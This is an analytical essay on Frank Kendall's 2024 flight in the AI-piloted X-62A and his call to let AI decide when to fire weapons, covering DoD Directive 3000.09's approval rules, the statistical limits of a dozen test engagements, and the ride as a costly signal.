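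The best reply is probably that removing the person takes more than changing a line of code. Pilots would have to learn to fight beside aircraft that fire on their own, and testers would have to find out what such aircraft do when their sensors give false readings. Both have to happen before a war starts. So the rivalry argument does support testing machines that make the decision to fire, but how soon to field them is a separate question.

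This argument also seems odd when applied to air combat. Kendall has usually said that a ruthless enemy gains time by caring less about civilians. That advantage would be large in a city, but in a fight between aircraft over open sea there are few civilians to consider, apart from those in airliners, so both sides can shoot quickly without being ruthless.

### "Better" than the person

Kendall concludes that if machines are faster, steadier and coming anyway, they should take over when they are better at the job. On 8 May 2024 he predicted that when machines can do these jobs better than people, "the machines are going to do the job". At the roundtable, which Mitchell Institute's *Autonomy and AI Assessment with Honorable Frank Kendall* (2026) dates to 16 July 2026, he advised that once AI was doing "a better job of deciding who to kill" than a person, "let the AI do it". He added, "But you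 got to be confident of that."

According to Military Times, Kendall said that the machine had to start out better than a human at their best, and that the Air Force would have to test whether it did exactly what its designers intended. In the book excerpt, he treats today's legal standard for harm to civilians as the minimum and asks whether machines should have to meet a higher one.

"Better" is fairly easy to measure in a dogfight, by seeing who gets into a firing position. There is no such measure for choosing targets, which involves two kinds of error. Kendall named both in December 2023: failing to engage something one should have engaged, and engaging civilians or one's own side. Reducing one often increases the other. Suppose ten enemy aircraft are mixed in with civilian traffic. A pilot shoots down eight of them and one airliner, and an AI shoots down all ten and two airliners. How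 many missed enemies an airliner is worth isn't an engineering question, but someone has to decide it before any test can show which did the better job.

Bob Work, the deputy defence secretary in 2016, thought that people and machines together would make better decisions than machines alone. Kendall replied that Work might be right, but that he didn't know for how long. If Work is right, an AI could beat every pilot in the Air Force and still be worse than a pilot with an AI adviser. At the December 2023 forum where Kendall said that a human in the loop would lose, General David Allvin, the Air Force chief of staff, seemed closer to Work's view. Allvin wanted algorithms to free analysts for "what only humans can do", which he said was to make the human decision.

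Some military writers doubt that being better would be enough. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Book Review* reports one book's finding that armed forces could not use unsupervised weapons in line with their legal and operational expectations, even if the technology worked. Commanders want to be able to redirect a weapon or call it off when the situation changes, and a good record of choosing targets doesn't give them that ability.

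### Did his view change?

Kendall's views on the main points have hardly changed since 2016. He was already saying then that machines would decide faster than people, that less scrupulous countries would let them, and that computers were improving in a way that put human beings at a disadvantage. "We still send human beings carrying rifles down trails to find the enemy," he complained, and *Lethal Autonomy* repeats the complaint ten years later. Between leaving the Pentagon in 2017 and becoming Air Force Secretary in 2021, he wrote a classified study for DARPA on the future of warfare, which he was trying to get declassified in January 2025. It isn't clear how much of the study, if any, went into the book.

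His tone has varied more, partly with his job. After the 2016 speech, a Pentagon spokesman quickly explained that Kendall had never suggested changing American policies or values. As Secretary, he usually followed a blunt remark with a reassurance about supervision or the law of armed conflict. He has had less need to do so since leaving office. Simon & Schuster describes *Lethal Autonomy* (2026) as an account of how AI and autonomous weapons will make today's militaries "almost entirely obsolete".

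In the book, Kendall treats lethal autonomy as desirable in itself, an argument he had only hinted at before. While in office, he mostly presented it as something that rivals would force on the United States. In the excerpt he asks whether restricting it would be wise even if a ban could work, and why anyone would prefer that humans kill and die in war if machines could do it for them. The argument works best if machines fight only other machines, but in July 2026 he was talking about deciding who to kill.

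In an interview in March 2026, Kendall said it was good to prevent completely autonomous killing. He was probably talking about the present then, and in July about some future point, after a lot of testing. He is less likely to have changed his mind in between, because his book was already due out that summer and he had presumably written most of it by March. He still hadn't said how anyone would know that the future point had arrived. The evidence he offered at the roundtable was his own flight, which he said had taught him that the AI was "already as good as our best pilots at this at least", meaning at dogfighting.

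## What do US rules require before an AI may release a weapon?

The rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a 2012 version. If an AI is to choose targets and attack them, three senior officials usually have to approve the weapon before formal development begins, and three have to approve it again before the forces can use it. The Air Force Secretary isn't one of these officials, so he can't approve such a weapon himself, even if he trusts the AI to decide when to fire. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office worked on the revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

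### Human judgment, but not for every shot

The directive's main requirement is that a weapon's design let its commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. It doesn't contain the phrase "human in the loop" or "meaningful human control", the phrase Kendall used in July 2024 to describe American policy.

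A commander can exercise judgment well before a missile launches, by deciding where to send a weapon, for how long and against what. Suppose a ship's captain switches the missile defences to automatic because 20 missiles are approaching. The captain has judged that anything coming from that direction at that speed is a threat, without approving each interception. The directive accepts this kind of advance judgment for some weapons, and exempts defences like these from senior review.

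It doesn't define "appropriate", and the campaign group Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised it for that. Leaving the word open has some merit, because the captain's level of judgment would be far too little for a drone hunting gunmen in a town. But the standard then depends on what the reviewing officials think is appropriate, and outsiders have little way of finding that out.

A weapon must also finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further instructions. Its controls must show trained operators what it is doing. The people who authorise or operate it must follow the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement, a force's orders about when it may fire. Kendall made the same point about responsibility in December 2023, when he said that "you don't enforce laws against machines" but against people, Breaking Defense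 reported.

### Testing without a pass mark

The directive requires realistic tests against an opponent who adapts, and analysis of unanticipated behaviour. Semi-autonomous weapons must meet the same requirements, even though they keep a human in the loop.

However, the directive itself sets no minimum thresholds for risk or reliability. It makes the Pentagon's research chief responsible for overseeing the setting of those thresholds. Tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected, and its makers must reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels". According to a note in the glossary, this doesn't mean getting the risk as low as possible by never attacking anything.

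Software that learns makes all this harder. The directive encourages fast retraining like the X-62A team's, since engineers must be able to reprogram a weapon quickly to correct faults. But after a weapon's initial operational testing, they have to check that each change hasn't weakened critical safety features. And if new algorithms make the weapon substantially different from the one officials approved, it needs a new senior review. It isn't obvious whether retraining an agent on last week's flights would count as a substantial difference, because the agent's behaviour might change while most of the code stayed the same.

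### Which weapons need senior approval

By default, any autonomous weapon system needs senior approval, even if a person is supervising it. The directive makes four exceptions:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only the targets or specific groups that an operator has selected, as long as they have no autonomous mode;
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, by firing at "materiel", meaning equipment;
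- supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, again by firing at materiel;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as some kinds of jamming.

The exception for uncrewed vehicles could matter a good deal for CCAs, because its wording doesn't require the attack to be sudden or massed. A CCA that shot down an incoming missile while a pilot supervised would probably qualify. It is less clear whether the exception would also cover shooting down the fighter that launched the missile, which depends on whether a jet with a pilot inside counts as materiel and how broadly the Pentagon is willing to define defence.

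For everything else, the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer, must all approve before formal development. All three approvals are needed again before fielding, but the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Kendall's old job as chief weapons buyer has since been split between those two under secretaries.

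The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", but not the directive's requirements for testing and human judgment. Breaking Defense described the power more broadly, as covering all the directive's restrictions. Only the four officials who sign at either stage of the review can request a waiver, so a service secretary would have to persuade one of them to ask.

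Much can happen before these rules apply, because formal development starts only after a good deal of design work and "fielding" excludes tests, exercises and experiments. The directive doesn't cover unarmed aircraft, so Kendall's flight, with its simulated missiles, almost certainly needed no approval under it.

Little is known about how strict the reviewers are. Human Rights Watch noted that, as of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through senior review. In October 2023, nine months after the revision, DefenseScoop (2023) found that the Pentagon still said little about the subject.

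### A worked example: a jet that may fire without asking

Suppose the Air Force wants a CCA that can patrol over the sea, out of radio contact. A commander will mark out a block of airspace, and for four hours the AI may shoot down any enemy fighter it identifies there without further human approval.

The Air Force would first classify the CCA. It is an autonomous weapon system because "any enemy fighter in this area" is a type of target, not a specific group. If the commander had instead ordered it to attack a particular flight of four fighters, it would be semi-autonomous and exempt from review. Adding a second mode in which it waits for permission wouldn't exempt it, because a weapon with both modes still needs review. The other exceptions don't apply either, because the CCA is attacking rather than defending and its missiles are lethal.

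The Air Force Secretary's opinion counts most at this point. The Secretary's department designs the aircraft, plans how to use it, arranges the tests and legal review, and trains the operators. The directive requires service secretaries to support only weapons that are technically feasible, lawful and consistent with its standards. A Secretary could therefore stop the project over doubts about the AI, but one who trusted it, as Kendall said he would, could only submit the project to the Under Secretary for Policy and argue for it.

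Before formal development, the three signers would check the design, the test plans and a preliminary legal review. The design must account for risks to anything that isn't a target, so they would presumably ask how the AI tells an enemy fighter from an airliner, or from a friendly jet whose identification signal has failed. They would also have to consider how to stop the AI, because the directive incorporates the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which require the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Nobody can send a stop order to an aircraft that has lost its radio link. The Air Force might address this by programming the CCA to hold fire and fly home if, say, its sensors disagreed, but the signers would have to decide whether that was enough.

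If they approved, the Air Force would build and test the aircraft, and the Pentagon's research and testing offices would oversee the work. The policy chief, the acquisition chief and the Vice Chairman would then review it again before fielding. This review would require results as well as plans, including a completed legal review and a demonstration that trained people could exercise appropriate judgment when using the aircraft. If any of the three refused, the Air Force couldn't field it without a waiver.

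Even then, a combatant commander, not the Secretary, would decide whether to send it on patrol, and would have to use it as the signers had approved. If they had approved it for open sea, moving it to crowded airspace over a city would probably require another review, because the operating environment would differ substantially. The commander would also choose the area, the four hours and the kind of target, and most of the human judgment in this example lies in those choices.

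### The rule in December 2026

As far as the public record shows, the January 2023 text is still in force, though a replacement is overdue. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth required companies selling AI to the Pentagon to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the order implied a reassessment of earlier restraints. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) concludes that a memo that month had "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgment.

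That conclusion was probably wrong, at least formally. On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which required Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The same memorandum expressly rescinded an earlier presidential memorandum on AI. The administration would hardly have ordered an update to the directive if it had thought the directive was no longer in force.

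The 90 days ended on 3 September, and no new public text seems to have appeared. The Pentagon may have issued one without announcing it. NSPM-11 also called for a classified annex, so outsiders might not see all the rules.

It is even harder to know whether anyone has used the waiver, because the directive doesn't require an announcement. ETO AGORA, a database of AI legislation, lists a provision that would require the Defense Secretary to tell the congressional defence committees about any waiver within 30 days, though the public might still not know.

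NSPM-11 criticizes "undue bureaucracy" under previous administrations, which suggests the update may speed up reviews, but the memorandum also calls for AI that is reliable and controllable. It uses "controllable" to mean that people can monitor a system and correct it as needed, a standard that a human on the loop could meet. A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a rapid rewrite might put American and allied forces at risk. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the danger if the new version cut testing short or left commanders less able to exercise judgment.

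The Pentagon wrote the directive and can rewrite it, so some in Congress want parts of it in law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill includes the phrase about appropriate levels of human judgment, although NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the bill doesn't specify what that judgment would involve. At present, a weapon still counts as semi-autonomous if a person selects its target from a list that AI drew up. The House committee is trying to close that gap, and its version would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Both versions are committee drafts, which often change before they become law.

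A new military command may also change who can propose an autonomous weapon. On 30 September, Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, with what he called "service-like authorities" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The directive already gives Special Operations Command the same duties as the service secretaries to design, test and submit weapons. If the new command got those duties too, it could propose the patrolling CCA without relying on the Air Force Secretary, but it would still need the same signatures.

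The command has no permanent commander yet, and Hegseth's target for establishing it is 1 October 2027. According to a Pentagon memo of 30 November, the defence secretary could "delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress didn't pass the necessary legislation (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Nothing reported about the memo concerns weapon approvals, so the command hasn't yet changed who grants them.

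### Was Kendall's remark compatible with the policy?

The January 2023 text was in force in May 2024. Kendall's remark didn't violate it on any reading, because it governs weapons rather than what officials say about them. How far the Air Force was from being allowed to act on the remark depends on what he meant.

If Kendall meant that the AI would choose when to fire at aircraft a pilot had already selected, the directive allowed it without senior review. It lists the "timing of when to fire" among the functions a semi-autonomous weapon may perform itself. The Air Force would still have had to test the weapon and review its legality.

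If Kendall meant that the AI would select its own targets in an area while a person watched, the policy also allowed that, but only after both rounds of approval. Human supervision wouldn't have removed this requirement, because the directive exempts supervised systems only when they are certain defensive weapons. An AI with nobody watching would have needed the same approvals. Those would have been harder to get, and using such a system would have broken Kendall's promise of human oversight, but the directive didn't prohibit it.

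Kendall's remark fits the policy least well if he meant that the software he had just flown with was ready to decide whether to release a weapon in war, which he probably didn't. The flight didn't test the software with real missiles, and flying an experimental jet well is not the operational testing that the directive requires.

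## How much could one flight show?

Kendall said he had seen enough during the flight to trust the AI with the decision to launch weapons. But people had settled most parts of that decision before the X-62A took off.

### The parts of a decision to fire

For a CCA to shoot down an unknown aircraft 60 miles away, a person or a program has to find and track it, identify it as hostile, confirm that the rules of engagement allow an attack, weigh the harm to anyone else, judge that the missile will hit, and fire. Armed forces call this sequence a kill chain. Kendall thinks the earlier steps, such as detecting targets and inferring an enemy's intent, blend into one another, and that the only sharp boundary is between them and firing. He may be right about the software, since one program could do several of these jobs at once, but testers can still check each job separately by setting up cases in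 which only that job is hard.

The agents on Kendall's flight almost certainly didn't have to find their opponent. According to *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025), an agent in the X-62A got nothing from sensors and instead "receives all requisite data from the adversary". The adversary presumably sent this data, such as its position and speed, over a data link. Gregory Search, who tests remotely piloted aircraft for the Air Force, estimates that fewer than 100 numbers might describe the opponent, whereas real sensors could produce megabits of data every second for the jet's computers to interpret.

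Chase Kohler, the chief spokesman for the test wing at Edwards, gave a somewhat different account in August 2026. He said that human operators locked onto the targets in the 2024 dogfights while the AI flew, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*. It isn't clear how the two accounts fit together, but in both of them the AI didn't find the target itself.

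The agent also didn't have to identify its one opponent, which was known in advance. If the F-16D that chased the X-62A that day was a separate aircraft keeping watch, a friendly jet of nearly the same shape was close by, and telling it from the opponent would have been a good test of identification. Nobody has reported that the agent received any data about the F-16D.

The test team had also given the agent permission to attack by planning a test point. The flight took place on a clear day in restricted airspace with simulated weapons, so a badly judged shot would have hurt nobody, and the agent had no bystanders to weigh against the value of the target.

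The agents did the rest, which was judging whether a shot would hit and flying to set one up. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* reports that the company, which took part in Kendall's flight, scored its agents on the accuracy of their gun engagements. So at least one developer's agents had practised more than getting behind the other aircraft, although it is unknown whether any agent took a simulated shot with Kendall on board.

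Later tests have covered a little more of the sequence. *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (Kohler, 2026) describes how, in April 2026, agents used live data from an infrared sensor to steer the X-62A towards another aircraft. This time the AI locked onto the target itself. Lockheed Martin counted 27 completed intercepts of a T-38 training jet in eight flights. The published accounts don't mention any failed attempts or suggest that the AI had to decide whether the T-38 was hostile.

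The team has not yet installed the equipment for that test. According to The Aviationist (2026), a new radar should let testers see whether agents can tell threats apart and how they respond with simulated missiles. Kohler expected the team to install it and make some limited flights by the end of 2026, with more elaborate tests early in 2027. As far as the public record shows, the X-62A's agents still hadn't had to identify an enemy more than two years after Kendall said he would trust such software to decide whether to launch weapons.

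### How good was it?

Kendall's first public assessment of the flying was fairly modest. On 8 May 2024 he called the contest "roughly an even fight" against a very good pilot and said the technology was "not quite ready yet". By July 2026, according to Military Times, he had concluded from the same flight that the AI was "already as good as our best pilots at this at least". He had extended the comparison from one opponent with two or three thousand hours to "our best pilots" and left out the caution about readiness. The Air Force had published no results from the flight in the meantime.

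Kendall's confidence seems to have grown without any new public evidence about the flight, but there are reasons not to make too much of this. He was speaking from memory at a roundtable, and "at this at least" limits his claim to dogfighting. Holding its own against a very good pilot is also some reason to think an agent is about as good as very good pilots generally. On both occasions, Kendall added that the AI would have done better against a weaker pilot, which is plausible, but it didn't fly against one that day.

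In May 2024, the Associated Press made a stronger claim than Kendall did. In its story, which the Los Angeles Times ran, Copp wrote that some versions of the AI tested on the X-62A were "already beating human pilots in air-to-air combat". She didn't attribute the claim to anyone and gave no score, so it could describe a version that had won a single engagement or one that had never lost. She may have been passing on what the test team told her about real flights or about the simulator. Air & Space Forces Magazine had reported that April that, according to the programme's manager, the AI consistently prevailed against human pilots in the simulator.

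The only public score, the 5–0 win in August 2020, also comes from a simulator. According to Johns Hopkins APL, the company Heron Systems built the winning agent. Nobody has suggested that Kendall flew with that agent nearly four years later.

Officials withheld the win-loss ratio from the live dogfights of 2023, citing "national security reasons", according to Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024). It is reasonable to keep the ratio from China, but without it outsiders have to take the general statements on trust, and "performed well" could describe many different scores.

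Shield AI's published standards required an agent to kill its opponent in more than 90% of offensive matches and be killed in fewer than 10% of defensive ones before a live flight. These are targets rather than results, and they come from a company with a product to sell, but they show that the outcome depends heavily on where the aircraft start. An agent that begins behind its opponent ought to win nearly every time, while survival is a good result for one that begins in front. Kendall didn't say how his engagements were split between the two positions, but if the split was even, an "even fight" might only mean that whoever started with the advantage usually won.

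### What a dozen engagements could prove

The results are secret, so the calculations here are illustrative and do not estimate how the AI did. They assume 12 engagements, the higher of Kendall's two figures, and at first treat each engagement as an independent trial of a single agent.

Suppose the agent got through all 12 engagements without a serious failure. If it fails with probability p in each engagement, its chance of doing that is (1 − p)¹², which falls to 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/12), or about 0.22. An agent that fails in 22% of engagements would therefore still produce a perfect record about one time in 20. By the usual standard of 95% confidence, a perfect record could rule out only failure rates higher than about 22%.

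The AI's win rate is no easier to estimate. Six wins in 12 fights would be compatible with a true win rate anywhere from 21% to 79%, again at 95% confidence. Kendall could have honestly described an even fight whether the AI typically wins about four fights in five or only about one in five.

The directive sets no figure for acceptable failures, so this example uses one in 1,000. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below that would take about 3,000 engagements without a failure, or 250 flights at a dozen engagements each. The Associated Press counted about two dozen flights similar to Kendall's since September 2023. If each had included 12 engagements without a failure, the total of 288 would have ruled out failure rates above roughly 1%.

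Even these figures overstate what the flight could show, because Kendall saw three versions of the software. If each flew four engagements without a failure, any one version could still have a failure rate of up to 53%. A version that failed half the time would complete four engagements without a failure one time in 16. Good results from one version are some evidence about a similar one, but it is hard to know how much, because a small change in training can alter behaviour in situations nobody thought to check.

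The speed of development makes it even harder to build up a long record on one piece of software. Valpiani told reporters that his team could load new software even while the jet was waiting to take off. This is a great advantage for engineers, but much of the record has to be rebuilt after each substantial change.

The engagements also shared conditions such as the opponent, the type of aircraft and the weather. If the agent had a weakness that this pilot never happened to exploit, none of the 12 engagements would have revealed it. Statisticians allow for this by counting similar trials as fewer independent ones. When trials come in groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, each group counts as only m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent trials. With three groups of four and an invented correlation of 0.5, the 12 engagements would count as about five. Five clean trials are consistent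 with a failure rate as high as about 45%. Nobody outside the programme could work out the real correlation.

All of this concerns dogfighting. The flight seems not to have tested whether the agent would make the mistake that worries most critics, attacking the wrong aircraft, because it had no wrong aircraft to choose. Its result is therefore compatible with any rate of that mistake.

### What Kendall had besides the flight

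The flight was not meant to prove the software reliable. Kendall was visiting a test programme that had been flying AI agents for well over a year, and he had spent the morning in briefings. As Secretary, he could presumably also see the scores that officials kept from reporters. His opinion of the AI's flying was therefore based on much more than a dozen engagements, although he talked afterwards as though the ride had persuaded him.

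The programme had a good safety record to show Kendall. Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* reports, citing a DARPA video, that the jet never violated human norms for safe flight.

Engineers can judge how well an agent flies without 250 real flights, because simulated engagements are cheap and provide strong evidence if the simulator is accurate. Live flights can check that accuracy. Each second in the air gives engineers a position, a speed and a load to compare with the simulator's prediction, so a single engagement can provide far more information than its result alone. Lockheed Martin took this approach in the missile-evasion tests it announced in February 2026, which covered more than 100 test points. According to The Aviationist, the work included algorithms to monitor how closely an agent's behaviour in the air matched its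 behaviour in simulation.

Simulation has never matched live flight perfectly. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reported some differences in the first flights, in December 2022. Shield AI's pilots later found that its agent closed in too aggressively for a gun shot, and suggested limiting its closing speed according to its distance from the target. Engineers added the limit to the agent's training, and the company reports that precision and safety improved immediately. This is how a test programme ought to work, and it gave Kendall decent grounds for confidence in the flying.

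The flight gave Kendall much weaker grounds for confidence about firing weapons, partly because of what the programme meant by trust. Valpiani defined it for reporters as "compliance with these well-codified norms", meaning the rules that keep pilots alive in practice dogfights, while still achieving the aims of the fight. Shield AI's examples of such rules, a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and at least 1,000 feet between aircraft, don't cover which targets a pilot may shoot at.

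DARPA also wanted to know whether a pilot would leave the dogfighting to the AI and concentrate on "larger battle management tasks". To find out, researchers at the University of Iowa flew test pilots in two-seat L-29 jets with sensors that recorded the pilots' physical responses, for clues to whether they trusted the AI. Good results in these tests would show that a pilot can stop worrying about the flying. If anything, that is a reason to leave the decision to fire with the pilot, who would have more attention for it.

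The programme's results are relevant to a narrow version of Kendall's remark. Once a pilot has picked out an enemy fighter and ordered an attack, the AI mainly has to get into position and choose when to fire. The agents had practised something close to that thousands of times. The results are much less relevant to choosing whom to attack.

By July 2026, Valpiani was a brigadier general managing DARPA's follow-on work, which is moving on to combat beyond visual range. Kendall had said CCAs were mainly meant for that kind of combat. Valpiani said AI could help people manage the complexity of such combat, but "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI would perform in the confusion of modern warfare, and whether it could be trusted there. DARPA (2026) published his comment on 16 July, the same day Kendall told the roundtable that the AI was as good as the best pilots. The two statements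 are compatible, since Kendall was talking about a dogfight with a known opponent.

### Outside the conditions it trained in

Machine-learning software tends to be least reliable in situations unlike its training. This problem is manageable in a dogfight between two F-16s, because the laws of aerodynamics are the same over California as anywhere else and an F-16's limits are well known. Identifying aircraft in a war is harder, because the software relies on sensors that an enemy is trying to fool.

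Search lists some of the ways those sensors can go wrong even without much interference from an enemy. A warning receiver may report a threat that isn't there. Radar can give ambiguous readings of a target's distance and speed, and an infrared camera may lose an aircraft that doesn't stand out against the sky. An agent that is given its opponent's position never has to cope with these problems, so its record doesn't show whether it could.

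Navigation can fail too. If an enemy jams GPS, a jet may have to estimate its position from its own movements, and Search reports that the error can grow by 0.8 nautical miles an hour or more. By the end of a four-hour patrol without GPS, a CCA could be more than three nautical miles from where its computer places it. Even if it dogfights well and identifies a fighter correctly, it might attack outside the area its commander had approved.

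The software that interprets the sensors can also fail when conditions differ from its training data. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that wants Congress to require human involvement in decisions to kill, gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston. It would do poorly on images of Russia or Germany, where the landscape differs, and might be as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. The example is an illustration, not an experimental result, and it concerns targets on the ground. Aircraft are probably easier to recognize in some respects, since the sky is a plainer background and the number of jet types is limited. But an opponent can use decoys and jamming to create conditions that weren't in the training data.

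The confidence is probably the more dangerous part. When Shield AI's agent flew too aggressively, the pilots noticed and told the engineers after landing. But a wrong identification can look exactly like a right one on a cockpit display, so people may not discover the mistake until they examine the wreckage.

Kendall could answer that the same methods will solve identification too. Agents went from a simulated tournament in 2020 to an even fight in a real jet in 2024, and by April 2026 they were using a live sensor. This progress supports his statement after the flight that the Air Force was "on the right path" better than it supports trusting the software with the whole decision.

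But dogfighting suits these methods unusually well. A simulator can stage billions of fights and score each one correctly, because it contains all the relevant facts. To train software to recognise enemies in the same way, engineers need to know how enemy jets, decoys and airliners will look to its sensors in combat, and the enemy will try to keep them from finding out. Fast progress at dogfighting is therefore a poor guide to how soon the software will be able to identify an enemy reliably.

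In his book, Kendall calls for stronger evidence than his flight could give. He suggests making a designated official and organisation responsible for testing whether an autonomous weapon complies with the law of armed conflict, much as authorities certify that an aircraft is fit to fly. A relevant test would put several aircraft in the air, some friendly or posing as civilian, and make the agent rely on its own sensors. The testers would count how often the agent attacked the wrong aircraft and how often it correctly held fire.

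## What was the ride meant to signal, and did it work?

According to the Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, Kendall went to Edwards to watch AI fly and to "make a public statement of confidence" in its future role in air combat. The story gives no source for the second purpose. Air & Space Forces Magazine (2024) called the ride "a high-profile show of confidence", and FLYING wrote that Kendall was backing up his words with action.

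Kendall's stated reasons were modest. In April Edwards Air Force Base announced that he would fly "to personally witness AI in a simulated combat environment". In the press release by Hatch and Kozaitis, he said he had wanted to return to Edwards for many reasons and that meeting the students was a highlight. He also said the flight had reinforced his belief in the programme's progress, which suggests he didn't need persuading. He did not say in any of these statements that he meant to persuade anyone else.

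Still, the Associated Press was probably right. Kendall announced the ride at a budget hearing, and the Air Force brought reporters to watch it. If he had only wanted to see the software work, he could have flown without publicity or reviewed the data on the ground.

### What makes a signal believable

Anyone selling a new technology will say that it works, so saying it persuades few people. The economist Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how an action can be more convincing than a claim. In his example, employers can't tell which applicants are productive. A productive worker is worth 2 to an employer and an unproductive one is worth 1. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, but unproductive workers need twice as much effort to get the same amount of it.

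A costly signal has to cost enough to deter people who would fake it. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with a certain diploma and 1 to everyone else. If the diploma costs an unproductive worker 1.5 and a productive worker 0.75, only the productive worker gains by getting it, so employers can rely on it. But if it costs them 0.5 and 0.25, both will get it and employers learn nothing from it.

James Fearon, a political scientist, applied the idea to governments in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). He distinguished between sinking costs and tying hands. A government sinks costs when it does something it must pay for whatever happens next, such as moving troops to a border. It ties its hands when it makes a public commitment that does it little harm unless it later backs down.

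Kendall partly committed himself to the flight by telling the Senate that he would go, because pulling out would then have been embarrassing. The ride itself exposed him to physical danger and the chance of a public failure. How much anyone should have learned from it depends on whether a secretary who doubted the software would have refused to go.

### What Kendall risked

A hypothetical example shows how much the safety pilot matters. Suppose one secretary trusts the software and thinks it makes a potentially fatal error in one engagement in 1,000, while another doubts it and thinks the rate is one in 20. Over 12 engagements with no protection, the first would expect about a 1.2% chance of at least one such error, and the second about 46%. Hardly anyone would accept the second risk to promote a budget request.

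If a safety pilot and automatic safety limits together catch 999 of every 1,000 errors, the trusting secretary's risk falls to about one in 80,000 and the doubter's to about one in 1,700. The doubter still sees roughly 50 times as much danger, but an official with something to gain might well accept either risk.

An observer should learn much less about the secretary's trust in the software from a ride with a safety pilot than from one without. Suppose the observer starts out thinking the secretary is equally likely to trust the software or doubt it. If 60% of secretaries who trust it and 5% of those who doubt it would ride without a safety pilot, seeing him do so should raise the observer's estimate that he trusts it to 92%. If 95% of those who trust it and 80% of those who doubt it would ride with a safety pilot, seeing him do that should raise the estimate only to 54%.

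The real protections worked better against some dangers than others. The altitude floor that Kendall described, 10,000 feet, left a good deal of room. A jet diving vertically from there at 550 miles an hour would hit the ground in about 12 seconds. Pulling out at 5g would take about 4,500 feet, so the safety pilot would have roughly seven seconds to notice and react. There would be less time if the floor was measured from sea level rather than from the ground, which Kendall didn't specify. Most errors would have left more time than this extreme case.

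A collision was harder to guard against. If the jets were head-on at their closest, the safety pilot would have had well under a second to act, so Kendall would have depended on the software limits and the pilot of the other F-16, who could also turn away. A collision was probably the largest risk he took by flying with the AI.

Kendall doesn't seem to have felt in much danger. "I wasn't terribly worried about the risk of the autonomy," Fox News quoted him as saying, and he told the Air Force's writers that he had felt no apprehension, although his family had plenty of questions. Someone who trusts the software should find the ride easy, so his calm is consistent with an honest signal. But someone who doubted the software and trusted the safety pilot could have said the same thing.

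Kendall also risked his reputation. If the safety pilot had taken over and ended the flight early, the Associated Press and NBC would have been there to report it while Congress was considering Kendall's budget. But the Air Force limited this risk. It chose who could attend, and a spokeswoman told The Washington Times (2024) that the newspaper would not be allowed to cover the flight. The Air Force also kept the results of the engagements secret, so reporters would not have found out if the AI agents had lost most of them.

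The main evidence of Kendall's sincerity is that he volunteered for the flight, which his job didn't require. Going through with it is weaker evidence. He might have backed out if he had thought the software was dangerous, but he would have had little reason to if he had thought it was safe but mediocre, especially after promising the Senate he would fly.

Kendall's spending plans were better evidence than the flight that he was serious about AI-piloted aircraft, and they were public before he flew. The Air Force wanted to spend $8.9 billion on CCAs over five years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kendall Will Fly on Autonomously-Piloted F-16 for a Sneak Peek*. That money could have gone to crewed fighters, and a secretary who thought the software would fail had a strong reason to spend it that way.

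### Whose life was at stake

If the ride was meant to support Kendall's remark about weapons, it also signalled confidence in the wrong thing. By boarding the jet, he showed that he trusted the AI not to crash with him inside, but his remark was about whether to trust it with a decision to kill other people. An official who vouches for an armed CCA's software is in no danger if the aircraft mistakes an airliner for a bomber.

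Observers could not tell from the ride whether Kendall would trust the AI to choose targets. A secretary who thought the AI flew superbly but should never choose a target would have been just as happy to take the ride.

Some people still drew the wrong conclusion. In a Fox News opinion piece, Rebecca Grant called Kendall's remark "a stunning statement" and reassured readers that the AI was apparently "good enough to verify the 'enemy' plane identity", but the agent hadn't had to identify its opponent. Task & Purpose was more careful, describing the flying and treating the question of whether anyone can trust AI to pull a trigger as a separate, unsettled debate.

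It is hard to think of a ride that would have sent the right signal. Kendall could have flown in an aircraft that an armed AI had to recognise as friendly, but no test director should allow that with live missiles, and if the missiles were simulated, a mistake by the AI would not have put him at risk.

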